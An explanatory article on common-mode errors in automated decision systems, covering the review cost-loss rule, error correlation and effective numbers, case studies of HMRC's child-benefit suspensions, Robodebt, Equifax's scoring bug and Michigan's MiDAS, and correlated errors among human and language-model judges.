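# Correlated and common-mode errors in automated decision systems

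## What is a common-mode error, and what does the usual review calculation assume?

Suppose an office employs a hundred clerks to decide claims for a benefit. They all make mistakes, but mostly different ones. One misreads a birth date at the end of a long shift, and another has never quite understood the rule about lodgers. Now suppose the office replaces them with one program that reads day-first dates as month-first. Most of the clerks' mistakes disappear, but the program makes the same mistake in every claim where the swapped date changes the answer, until somebody notices.

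The clerks and the program could have the same average error rate over many years but differ in whether their errors occur separately or together. That difference affects how much human checking is worth paying for, but the standard calculation leaves it out.

The program is an automated decision system, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which applies to Canadian federal departments, defines as any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the term includes fixed rules as well as machine learning, and systems that only give an officer a score or a summary as well as systems that decide alone. The guide excludes software that only applies a clear statutory rule, such as a minimum age of 18. There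 is no reason to keep that exception when studying shared errors, because a mistyped age limit repeats just as reliably as a defect in a neural network.

A **case-specific error** is a wrong decision whose cause does not affect other cases, like the clerk's misread birth date. A **shared flaw** is one defect in a model, rule, data source or update that makes many decisions wrong. A **common-mode error** is a wrong decision caused by a shared flaw. The date bug is one shared flaw, and each wrong decision it causes is a common-mode error.

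Clerks and programs both make common-mode and independent errors, but in different proportions. Clerks work from the same manual, so they share some flaws. A single model can also make errors that do not repeat. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on the mistakes of clinicians and large language models, cites evidence that a model gives inconsistent answers when run repeatedly on identical inputs.

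### Common mode and common cause

The terms "common cause failure" and "common mode failure" come from reliability engineering, where engineers worry that a backup will fail together with the thing it backs up. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety glossary defines a common cause failure as the failure of two or more components because of a single event or cause. A common mode failure is the special case in which the components also fail in the same way. If a flood shorts out a pump and jams a valve, the two failures have a common cause but different modes. A batch of pumps that all seize because of the same bearing defect is an example of both terms.

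Other bodies define these terms differently. The drilling industry's glossary, the IADC Lexicon, under *Common Mode Failures*, reproduces an international technical report that uses the phrase only for the manner of failure, so the causes may differ. The glossary's entry for *Common-Cause Failure* includes a note from a 2009 petroleum standard that "common mode" is not a precise term. Even "common cause" has no agreed meaning, according to *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*. The IAEA's usage fits automated decisions well enough, because the decisions go wrong from one cause and usually in the same way. "Common-mode error" can therefore refer to the individual wrong decisions, while "common-cause failure" remains the engineers' term for the event behind them.

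Engineers have worked out in more detail why such failures spread. In the lecture slides *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand splits the shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several did. Typical coupling factors include shared design, software and procedures. By that standard an automated decision system is close to a worst case, because every decision passes through the same software. The failures need not happen at the same time. In Rausand's example, rising humidity in a room makes every gas detector there more likely to fail, but the failures may come far apart. A shared flaw in a decision system can also produce errors spread over time when only a few of the claims that trigger it arrive each day.

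The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) includes in its definition of common cause failures that they "would otherwise be considered independent of one another". Someone who looks at the wrong decisions one at a time has no particular reason to connect them.

### The per-case review rule

Organisations commonly have people check some of a system's decisions. They can use expected values to calculate whether a given check is worth its cost. Let p be the probability that the decision is wrong, L the loss if a wrong decision stands, c the cost of a review, and d the probability that the reviewer catches and corrects an error if there is one.

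Leaving the decision alone costs pL on average. Reviewing it costs c for certain, plus the loss from errors that the reviewer misses, which is (1 − d)pL on average. Review is the cheaper course when

c + (1 − d)pL < pL,

and subtracting (1 − d)pL from both sides leaves

d × p × L > c.

Under this per-case review rule, a case is worth reviewing if the expected loss that review prevents exceeds the cost of review. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves the rule for fields that software extracts from invoices and bank statements. Review has the lower expected loss if and only if q < 1 − r_H − c/L, where q is the probability that the field is correct and r_H is the probability that it is still wrong after review. Substituting q = 1 − p and r_H = (1 − d)p gives the condition above. This substitution assumes that the reviewer removes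 a share d of the errors and introduces no new ones.

A running example with invented numbers shows the rule at work.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Decisions per year | 1,000,000 |
| Loss per uncorrected error (L) | $200 |
| Cost per review (c) | $3 |
| Probability that a review catches and corrects an error (d) | 0.8 |
| Case-specific errors, every year | 0.5% of decisions |
| Chance of a shared flaw in any one year | 5% |
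| Further wrong decisions in a year with the flaw | 10% of decisions |
| Mean error rate (p) | 0.5% + 5% × 10% = 1% |

At p = 1%, a review costs $3 and prevents an average loss of 0.8 × 0.01 × $200 = $1.60, so an operator who follows the rule reviews nothing. Review saves more than it costs only if the error rate exceeds c/(dL) = 3/160, or about 1.9%.

Changing d would not change this result. A value of 0.8 matches the baseline assumption in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment reviews in the main US food-assistance programme, that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged to them. The paper's alternatives are 60% and 100%, which would make a review in the running example worth $1.20 and $2.00, so a review would cost more than it saves even with a perfect reviewer.

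The same comparison appears in several literatures. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) presents it as the standard cost-loss model, citing Murphy (1977), in which an answer goes to a reviewer exactly when the probability of a fault exceeds the ratio of review cost to loss. Other versions relax parts of this set-up. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) let the loss depend on the direction of the error. They test a model that predicts whether river water will be too warm for salmon, and set the loss from a missed warm day at 100 times the cost of a review and the loss from a false alarm at 3 times. With a perfect reviewer, an all-clear from the model needs checking once its probability of error passes 1%, but a warning needs checking only once it passes 33%.

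Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a checker who decides how long to look. Checking then saves time only if the error rate is above a threshold. The threshold is the average time needed to find a defect, divided by the difference between the time lost to a missed defect and the time needed to repair one caught in time. If finding a defect takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 minutes and missing it loses 600 minutes, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

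### Where independence enters

The derivation covers a single case and assumes nothing about how errors in different cases are related. The average saving on the reviewed cases does not depend on such an assumption, because expected values add up whether or not the errors are correlated. The assumption of independence enters in two places when an operator extends the calculation from one case to a million.

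One is the value of a review. Yu and colleagues make the step explicit in a proof about limited review budgets: sending a case to the reviewer changes the total cost by that case's own expected saving, whichever other cases are also reviewed. This is correct if errors are independent and the operator already knows their rate, because an error in one claim then reveals nothing about the next. It is incorrect when claims share a flaw, because the $1.60 leaves out what reviewing one claim can do for the others. A reviewer who finds a swapped date has learned something about every other claim with a date in it, and may be able to get the program fixed.

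The other is the forecast of totals. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, choose which cases to send to reviewers, whom they assume to be perfect, and calculate the expected numbers of correct and incorrect decisions by adding up the probabilities of the individual cases. The sum is correct as an average, but it is misleading if the operator reads it as a forecast for a particular year. In the running example, the sum is 10,000 errors. If errors were independent, the standard deviation would be √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 100, and nearly every year would have within a few hundred of 10,000 errors. In the example, however, nineteen years in twenty have about 5,000 errors and the twentieth has about 105,000, so the yearly loss is far less predictable than the average suggests.

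Some recent work considers correlated errors. Lonkar lists them among the complications that a practical version of the rule may have to include. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) goes further and offers error guarantees that require no distributional assumptions about the sequence of errors, so errors may cluster in any pattern. However, the guarantees rely on a different strong assumption, that the auditor corrects every error in the cases audited.

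### A random error rate

The simplest way to represent shared errors is to let the error rate itself be random. The model draws the year's error rate, Q, at random, and each decision that year then goes wrong with probability Q, independently of the others. The same mathematics applies to credit defaults. *Machine Learning in the default prediction of credit portfolios* (Doria, Luciano and Semeraro, 2022) uses this model for credit-card holders who fail to pay and calls it an "exchangeable Bernoulli mixture" ("Bernoulli" because each outcome is yes or no, "exchangeable" because all cases are treated alike). *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* describes a common variant in which Q follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. In *Robust Bernoulli Mixture Models for Credit Portfolio Risk* (2024), defaults are likewise independent given a common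 risk factor, and positively dependent overall.

Errors that are independent once Q is known are still correlated for anyone who does not know Q. One wrong decision is a sign that Q may be high this year, and therefore that other decisions are more likely to be wrong.

To put a number on this, give each decision an error indicator that equals 1 if the decision is wrong and 0 if it is right. The probability that two given decisions are both wrong is the mean of Q². Were they independent, it would be p², where p is the mean of Q. The difference between the two is the covariance of the indicators, and it is also, by definition, the variance of Q. Dividing by the variance of a single indicator, p(1 − p), gives the error correlation:

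ρ = Var(Q) / (p(1 − p)).

In the running example, Q is 0.5% with probability 0.95 and 10.5% with probability 0.05. The variance of a quantity with two possible values is the squared gap between them times the product of their probabilities, which here is 0.10² × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.000475. Dividing this by p(1 − p) = 0.0099 gives a ρ of about 0.048.

A correlation of 0.048 matters here, though it would be negligible in many fields. If one decision picked at random from a year is wrong, the probability that a second one from the same year is wrong rises from 1% to 5.75%. The model also understates what a well-informed reviewer could do, because it treats all of a year's decisions alike, while a real flaw affects the cases that match it. A reviewer who knew that the problem was day-first dates could go straight to those claims, but nobody knows that until the flaw is discovered.

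### The effective number

Correlation also reduces how much a set of observations is worth as evidence. The average of n independent indicators has variance p(1 − p)/n. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. In terms of precision, then, n correlated observations are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which is their effective number. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula to Kish's work of 1965 and applies it to nine language models that judge the same items. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes.

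As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is about 21 in the running example. A full year of a million decisions therefore estimates the long-run error rate of 1% no more precisely than about 21 independent decisions would, even if someone correctly determined whether each of the million was an error.

A random sample of a year's decisions still measures that year's error rate with ordinary precision, because the errors are independent once Q has taken its value. The long-run rate is harder to estimate because it depends on how often flaws occur, and each year provides only one observation of that. In the example system, there is a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that no shared flaw occurs in the first five years. After five such years, the records would contain five million decisions and show an error rate very close to 0.5%, half the true long-run rate.

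## How does one flaw become thousands of wrong decisions?

The number of wrong decisions a shared flaw causes equals the number of decisions the system makes per day, times the share of them the flaw makes wrong, times the number of days before someone stops it. In the running example, the system makes about 2,740 decisions a day, so a flaw that spoils 10% of them causes about 274 errors a day, which cost about $55,000 a day. The flaw causes 100,000 errors if it lasts all year and about 6,000 if someone stops it after 22 days.

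An operator usually knows the daily volume in advance but learns the other two quantities only after something goes wrong, so past failures are the main evidence of how large those two can be. The flaw spread differently in each of the four cases below: through incomplete data, a wrong rule, a coding fault, and a procedure that made accusations automatically.

### Incomplete data: child benefit in the UK

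HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK. But after the first claim, HMRC may have no contact with a family until the child turns 16, so it can keep paying for years after the family emigrates. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what happened when HMRC tried to find these families using travel data from the Home Office, the interior ministry.

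The data came mainly from the passenger details that carriers collect before departure. These show who intended to travel, so a parent who cancelled a trip at the last minute could appear to have left. At first HMRC used only flight data, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel could appear never to have returned. So could someone in Northern Ireland who flew back to Dublin and crossed the land border. HMRC knew the data had limitations, and the Home Office had advised it not to determine residence from them alone.

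In a pilot from March to December 2024, HMRC gave the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 Child Benefit claimants. The Home Office identified 4,262 who had apparently been abroad for 12 weeks or more. HMRC dropped 79 of these for reasons such as the claimant's death. Experienced staff then checked the rest in the payroll tax system (PAYE) and dropped another 527 who still seemed to be working in the UK. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656, asked them for proof of residence, and eventually judged 61% of them ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries. The pilot looked like a success, although 39% of these people were entitled to the payments HMRC had suspended.

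Before the wider rollout in August 2025, HMRC moved the payroll check from the start of the process to the end, which was the most damaging change. It had planned to use staff with compliance experience, but they were not available in time, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. The letter to people who had travelled to the European Economic Area also grew from six pages to 14, with more than 70 questions. Staff agreed both changes at a workshop in May 2025. An internal audit later found that no senior official had been responsible for the programme and that nobody had formally assessed the risks of the changes.

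The remaining change was unplanned. The pilot had covered absences in the previous 12 months, but the rollout data covered five years. This made HMRC more likely to question a family about an absence that ended before the child was born. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the match rate was about the same as in the pilot. Watching that rate was a reasonable precaution, but it can stay the same even when the kinds of cases being matched change.

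By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. The National Audit Office compared the outcomes with those of the pilot, using figures from April 2026.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by the payroll check | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
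| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The eligible claimants and those whom the payroll check removed total 14,156 people, or 59% of those suspended, up from 39% in the pilot. Moving the check accounts for part of that rise. If HMRC had removed the 5,327 people before suspending anyone, the share would still have been about 48%.

HMRC attributes the difference between the two stages to its decision, once the problems were known, to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The National Audit Office agrees that this probably made eligibility easier to confirm. HMRC also used a simpler payroll check than in the pilot, and doubtful cases tended to go in the claimant's favour. The 59% may therefore include some people who were not entitled to the money. It could also omit some who were, because HMRC's procedure was to end payments to people who did not reply, whatever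 their reason.

HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making and that its staff made all 23,794 suspension decisions. Even if they did, they worked from the same travel data, and HMRC had removed the step most likely to show them that the data were wrong.

The first signs of trouble came from claimants. HMRC tracked how many ineligible claims it found and the losses it prevented, but it had no direct measure of how claimants fared. In the week of 15 September it handled calls equal to 4% of open enquiries, and two weeks later the figure was 13%. The warning was less clear then than it is in hindsight, because the figure had briefly reached 10% in August, when there were few cases, and complaints about Child Benefit in general did not rise. HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act, about when journalists and MPs took up the matter.

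The delay was harmful because HMRC was opening enquiries faster every week. It opened about 2,000 in the first seven weeks, then 5,240 in the week of 20 October, the busiest week of the rollout, after it had recognised the problem. HMRC opened nearly 6,000 enquiries, a quarter of the total, in that week and the next, about 370 of them without suspending payment.

HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October and ran the simplified payroll check on all open cases, which let it restore 5,327 payments automatically by mid-November. The other eligible claimants had to wait for individual decisions, and HMRC had completed 93% of all eligible cases by the end of December. It handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, which is a poor measure of the harm because claimants had told journalists about sudden losses of income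 and demands for repayment. HMRC has not yet calculated what the repair work cost. It estimates that the rollout saved £60 million before costs, less than the £128 million it had expected in the first year, mainly because it completed fewer enquiries than planned.

HMRC restarted the programme in March 2026, returning the payroll check to the beginning and adding ferry and rail data. It now gives people a month to reply before suspending anything, and it excludes Northern Ireland claimants who travel to Ireland. It also capped new enquiries at 50 a week, rising to 100 in the second half of April, and had a separate team check the handling of every case. The cap may matter as much as the better data, because at 50 cases a week, a flaw that went unnoticed for two months would affect about 400 families at most.

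### A wrong rule: Robodebt in Australia

A system can also go wrong with accurate data. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits because they had under-reported their earnings. The tax office had reliable figures for what employers had paid recipients, but they covered a whole year or a whole period of employment, while entitlement to benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. The scheme estimated fortnightly earnings by dividing the total evenly among the fortnights.

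Suppose a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. A woman claims it for 13 fortnights while she is out of work, then stops claiming and works for the other 13 fortnights of the year at $2,000 a fortnight. She has earned $26,000 and owes nothing. Averaging her earnings over the year gives her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she was unemployed. She therefore appears to have been overpaid by 0.5 × $900, or $450, in each of her 13 fortnights on the benefit, and the scheme would have claimed a debt of $5,850.

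Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose earnings never vary. But people who claim unemployment benefits or student payments often have casual or seasonal work, or work for only part of the year, so the government applied the rule to the people for whom it was least accurate. The share of cases a flaw affects depends on the population as well as the flaw, and a rule that did well in a test on steady earners could still fail badly for these claimants.

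Before Robodebt, an official who found a discrepancy would normally investigate it, if necessary by getting payslips from the employer. Robodebt left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they could not, or did not reply, the averaged figure stood. Removing the investigation let the government pursue far more cases, but it also removed the step at which an official would have seen that the income was uneven.

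The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that such averaging was inconsistent with the law. Recipients' complaints drew wide press coverage from the end of 2016. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals repeatedly held that averaging could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal those decisions, so each one settled a single case and the scheme carried on. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, when it was about to concede a test case in the Federal Court.

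People inside and outside the government had identified the flaw, so ignorance explains little of the delay of more than four years. There was no way to turn a finding about one debt into a decision about all of them. When the Federal Court approved a first class-action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this.

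Correcting the errors has taken longer than the scheme ran. The government refunded or cancelled the debts, and in 2022 it distributed about A$112 million from the first settlement. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, plus A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. Excluding refunds, the two settlements total about A$660 million. The law firm running the new settlement expects payments to people who chose an individual assessment to begin in mid-2028, 13 years after Robodebt began.

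### A coding fault: Equifax's credit scores

Equifax is one of the three large American companies that collect information on people's borrowing and sell it to lenders, often as a credit score. On 17 March 2022 it changed the code on a server that calculated scores, putting what the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) called "test code" into the live system. As a result, some scoring models used a fixed date instead of the current one, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), a settlement with Equifax.

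The wrong date mattered because many inputs to a credit score depend on time. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022), which relied on an unnamed industry source, cites the number of credit inquiries in the past month and the age of a person's oldest account as examples. If the date is stuck, the program measures both from the wrong day. Equifax said the underlying credit records were correct, so anyone who checked a customer's file for mistakes would have found none.

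*Equifax Coding Error* (2022), a notice from the large US mortgage financier Fannie Mae, reports that the flaw affected about 12% of scores. That is close to the 10% in the running example, though Equifax's flaw lasted three weeks and the example's lasts a year. Most of the errors were small. According to the trade magazine's source, fewer than 9% of the mortgage scores moved by up to 10 points, fewer than 3% by 11 to 20, and fewer than 1% by more than 20.

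Estimates of the number of people affected range from thousands to millions because they count different things. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) gives about four million as the number for whom Equifax reported a changed score or input. According to the CFPB's order, Equifax's analysis found more than 600,000 people whose scores fell by at least 10 points, and 139,000 whose scores fell by at least 25. In a public statement, Equifax reported fewer than 300,000 shifts of 25 points or more among people seeking credit, and noted that a different score does not necessarily lead to a different decision. The CFPB estimated only that thousands of borrowers may have received worse terms. Four million is therefore far too high for the number of common-mode errors in lending decisions, as opposed to scores, and no precise number is available.

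Equifax reacted quickly by the standards of the other cases. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), the company began investigating on 22 March, five days after the change. It partly repaired the flaw on 6 April and fully repaired it on 8 April, 17 days after the investigation began, and was issuing wrong scores in the meantime. Lenders heard about the problem only around 20 May, six weeks after the repair, if the magazine's source is right, and Equifax was not notifying consumers at that point. In a letter to the company, the Office of Senator Warren criticised it for failing to give full information to lenders, consumers or the public.

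No one would normally recalculate an individual score, so the relevant human check was the code review before release. The Pennsylvania settlement focuses on this stage. It requires Equifax to review the development and testing of any change that could reasonably be expected to harm credit scores, involving its Change Advisory Board where appropriate. Equifax must also train staff to keep test systems separate from live ones.

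Once Equifax knew about the fault, it could measure the effect on everyone at once. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) describes an analysis in which the company compared the scores it had issued with simulated scores from the corrected code. This was possible because the calculation is deterministic, whereas someone would have to find a hundred clerks' separate mistakes one by one. But rerunning the calculation does not undo a loan refusal or a higher interest rate that a customer has already accepted.

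Even in a company's own records, errors can remain after the code that caused them is fixed. Another coding error in March 2022 duplicated debt-collection entries in 46,400 of Equifax's consumer files. The CFPB found that Equifax fixed the code on 12 April but was still removing the duplicates in November. During the clean-up, Equifax found 10,000 more duplicates that its systems had created since January 2020.

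The legal costs are still growing. Equifax paid Pennsylvania $485,000, and National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* reports a $725,000 settlement with New York, where the company estimated that the error had lowered about 76,000 people's scores. The CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* records a $15 million penalty, but this also covers serious failings in how Equifax handled consumers' disputes. The largest sum is the $100 million class settlement, in which Equifax denies liability. A federal court gave it preliminary approval on 17 August 2026, and Gibbs Mura's *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action* gives 22 January 2027 as the date of the final hearing. The fund amounts to about $25 per class member before legal fees, although only those who file valid claims will share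 it.

### Automated accusation: MiDAS in Michigan

In October 2013 the US state of Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide who qualified for unemployment benefits and which recipients had committed fraud. For almost two years it issued findings of fraud without human involvement. Government Technology, a trade magazine, reported that MiDAS falsely accused at least 20,000 residents. Michigan imposed penalties of four times the sum in dispute, so many of them received demands for tens of thousands of dollars. The state collected the money from wages and tax refunds.

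The cause is less clear than in the other cases. State officials refused to explain why the accusations were wrong, and would neither confirm nor deny that the agency had corrupted its data when it moved records from a 30-year-old mainframe. People who sued over the system gave a different account, which a federal appeals court summarised in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). They alleged that MiDAS spread a worker's earnings evenly over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt did, and treated the resulting discrepancies as signs of fraud. It then sent a questionnaire to the worker's online account. Many of these workers had stopped claiming benefits and no longer checked their accounts, but the system treated failure to reply within ten days as grounds for a finding of fraud.

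If that account is right, the procedure was a shared flaw, separate from any fault in the data. Fraud requires intent, and an unanswered message is very weak evidence of intent. An official who telephoned a few of these people would soon have learned that they had not seen the questionnaire. When a program treats silence as confirmation, everyone who misses the message is accused of fraud and has no chance to correct the error until the penalties arrive.

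After the state reviewed the cases, the Associated Press (2017) reported that 93% of the computer's fraud determinations were wrong. This figure covers only accusations of fraud, and most of the system's decisions did not concern fraud, so it cannot be compared directly with the 1% in the running example. It does mean that an accusation from MiDAS was almost worthless as evidence of guilt.

Appeals did not stop the flaw. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals reached more than 26,000 in April 2015. In cases that did not involve fraud, judges sided with the agency only 21% of the time. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so the agency's other decisions were probably better than this. Still, such a high loss rate should have prompted someone to look for a common cause. Each appeal dealt with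 only one claimant, so a win did not help others affected by the same flaw.

Officials stopped using the system without human intervention in August 2015, but according to Government Technology, records show that they should have known about the data problem more than a year earlier. The agency kept MiDAS but now requires a person to verify each finding of fraud, a change it announced in the autumn of 2015. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that in April 2016 auditors were still telling the agency to explain its fraud accusations better to the people it accused. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court confirmed that claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle their class action.

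### How the flaws came to light

In three of the four cases, the pressure to stop came largely from outside the organisation. Claimants phoned HMRC, and journalists and members of Parliament repeated their complaints. Australia conceded in court after years of press coverage and tribunal decisions. In Michigan, accused claimants filled the appeals system with cases. Equifax may be an exception, since it was investigating within five days, but the public settlements do not show whether an employee or a customer noticed first.

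Complaints are a slow way to detect a shared flaw, and they work only for some kinds of error. The person affected has to know that something is wrong. A parent notices when a monthly payment fails to arrive, but a borrower who is charged a slightly higher interest rate has no reason to suspect a stuck date on a server. The error also has to hurt someone who can complain. If HMRC's data had wrongly shown emigrants to be living in the UK, the families would have kept receiving money, and few would have reported the mistake. Checks on randomly chosen decisions do not depend on complaints, and might have exposed some of these flaws sooner.

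Every organisation went on making wrong decisions after somebody had good reason to suspect the flaw, so detection alone was not enough to limit the harm. The delay was about two weeks at HMRC, 17 days at Equifax, more than a year in Michigan and more than four years in Australia. The two shorter delays were mostly spent finding a remedy. In the two longer ones, officials either failed to act on the evidence they had or resisted the conclusion, and better detection would have helped less.

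These cases show how a shared flaw can spread, but not how often one occurs. They are known because they harmed many people and led to audits, inquiries or lawsuits. Flaws that programmers fix quickly or that nobody finds rarely leave a public record. There is also no count of the automated systems that ran over the same years without a serious shared flaw, so there is no way to calculate a rate. The 5% annual chance in the running example is an assumption, and well-known failures cannot confirm it or provide a better estimate.

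## Are human reviewers' errors independent?

The usual case for human review assumes that people's mistakes are random, so a reviewer should catch most of a program's errors. HMRC's wrongful suspensions give reason to doubt this, because HMRC says its staff made every one of those decisions.

Human reviewers' errors are dependent both across cases and across checkers. One wrong decision makes others more likely, so the yearly total of errors is unpredictable. A checker is also more likely to miss an error that another checker has missed, which reduces what a review adds. The errors are dependent because some cases are hard for everyone, colleagues learn from the same training and guidelines, and reviewers often see the same machine recommendation before they decide.

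### Bias and noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in their book *Noise* (2021), divide errors of judgment into bias and noise. Bias is the average error. Noise is the unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be the same. If noise is measured as a standard deviation, the two combine simply:

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Suppose assessors set compensation awards $20 too low on average, with a standard deviation of $60. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, or 400 + 3,600 = 4,000. Averaging the awards of nine independent assessors divides the variance by nine, which reduces the error to 400 + 400 = 800. Adding more assessors would shrink the variance towards zero, but the 400 from bias would remain.

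The book describes a noise audit at an insurance company, in which underwriters separately set premiums for the same cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the pair's average, so if one underwriter set a premium of $9,500, another might set it at $16,700.

That is a poor result for the company's customers, since overcharging one client does not make up for undercharging another. It is mildly reassuring about common-mode errors, though, because underwriters who disagree so widely cannot all be making the same mistake to the same degree. A noise audit cannot measure bias, because it compares the judgments with each other and not with a correct answer. The underwriters in an office with very little noise may be accurate, or they may all be wrong in the same way.

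Errors that look like noise across an office can be bias within one person's caseload. A clerk who misunderstands the rule about lodgers gets every claim that depends on it wrong, so that clerk's errors are correlated. The damage is limited because the other clerks do not share the misunderstanding.

Suppose the cases in the running example are divided among 100 clerks, who each decide 10,000 a year and each have a separate 5% chance of developing a personal flaw that spoils a further 10% of that clerk's decisions. The mean is still 10,000 errors a year, but the standard deviation is about 2,200, compared with about 21,800 when a single flaw affects all the decisions. If errors were fully independent, it would be about 100. Even in this favourable example, human errors are far from independent across cases, but dividing the work among many people removes most of the risk of a very bad year.

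### The same hard cases

Dividing the labour does not help if everyone finds the same cases difficult. Kohli's study of nine language models from seven families allows a rough comparison with people on this point. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets in which 100 people had labelled every item. In two of them, MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads a pair of sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge chooses the more plausible of two hypotheses. An answer counts as wrong if it differs from the majority answer of the 100 people.

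| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation, nine models | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective number, nine models | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Effective number, ten simulated people | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |
| Accuracy of the models' majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy if the models erred independently | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

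The majority vote fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of what independent models would have achieved, and on two datasets it did worse than the best single model. On MNLI, all nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02%.

Kohli tried several ways to reduce the dependence. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers left the effective number on MNLI at about 2.2. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes also helped little, and the stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy.

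Hard items explain only a little of the gap. Kohli's prediction allowed for difficulty, measured by how much the people disagreed, but this accounted for just 6.8% of the gap on MNLI. With a finer measure of difficulty, between 66% and 87% of the gap remained unexplained across the datasets. Even on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. The models evidently share tendencies that item difficulty doesn't explain. Models from different companies share them too, since two models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than two from different developers.

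The human panels look much better, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, but Kohli simulated them by drawing ten labels at random from the 100 that each item had received, because the study did not have ten people who had each answered all the items. If 30 of the 100 people got an item wrong, each simulated person had a 30% chance of getting it wrong, regardless of their answers to other items.

This is the random error rate model again, with items in place of years. For a given average error rate, the correlation between two simulated people's errors depends only on how much the share of wrong answers varies across items. The calculation therefore accounts for hard cases but not for the habits of particular people, so two annotators who had learned the same mistaken rule of thumb would appear no more correlated than any other pair.

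Working backwards from the effective numbers gives human error correlations of about 0.08 for MNLI, 0.12 for SNLI and 0.16 for AlphaNLI. These are reasonable estimates for strangers picked at random from the annotator pool, but are probably too low for colleagues who use the same manual.

The answer key also favors the human panels. The majority of the 100 people defines the right answer, so a mistake that most of them made counts as correct, and any bias they all share goes undetected. The panels also differed slightly in size, with ten members in the human panels and nine in the model panels. Nine simulated people with the same correlations would be worth about 3.9 to 5.5 votes. People's errors may well be less correlated than these models' errors, but the comparison cannot establish by how much. It does suggest that hard cases alone are enough to reduce ten people to the equivalent of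 four to six.

### The same training and guidelines

Nuclear engineers have had to quantify the dependence between colleagues, because a plant's safety case often relies on one person checking another. The standard source is Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980; final edition 1983), which sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and Guttmann treat complete independence between human actions as unusual, and expect more dependence between people the more similar their training, status and responsibilities are.

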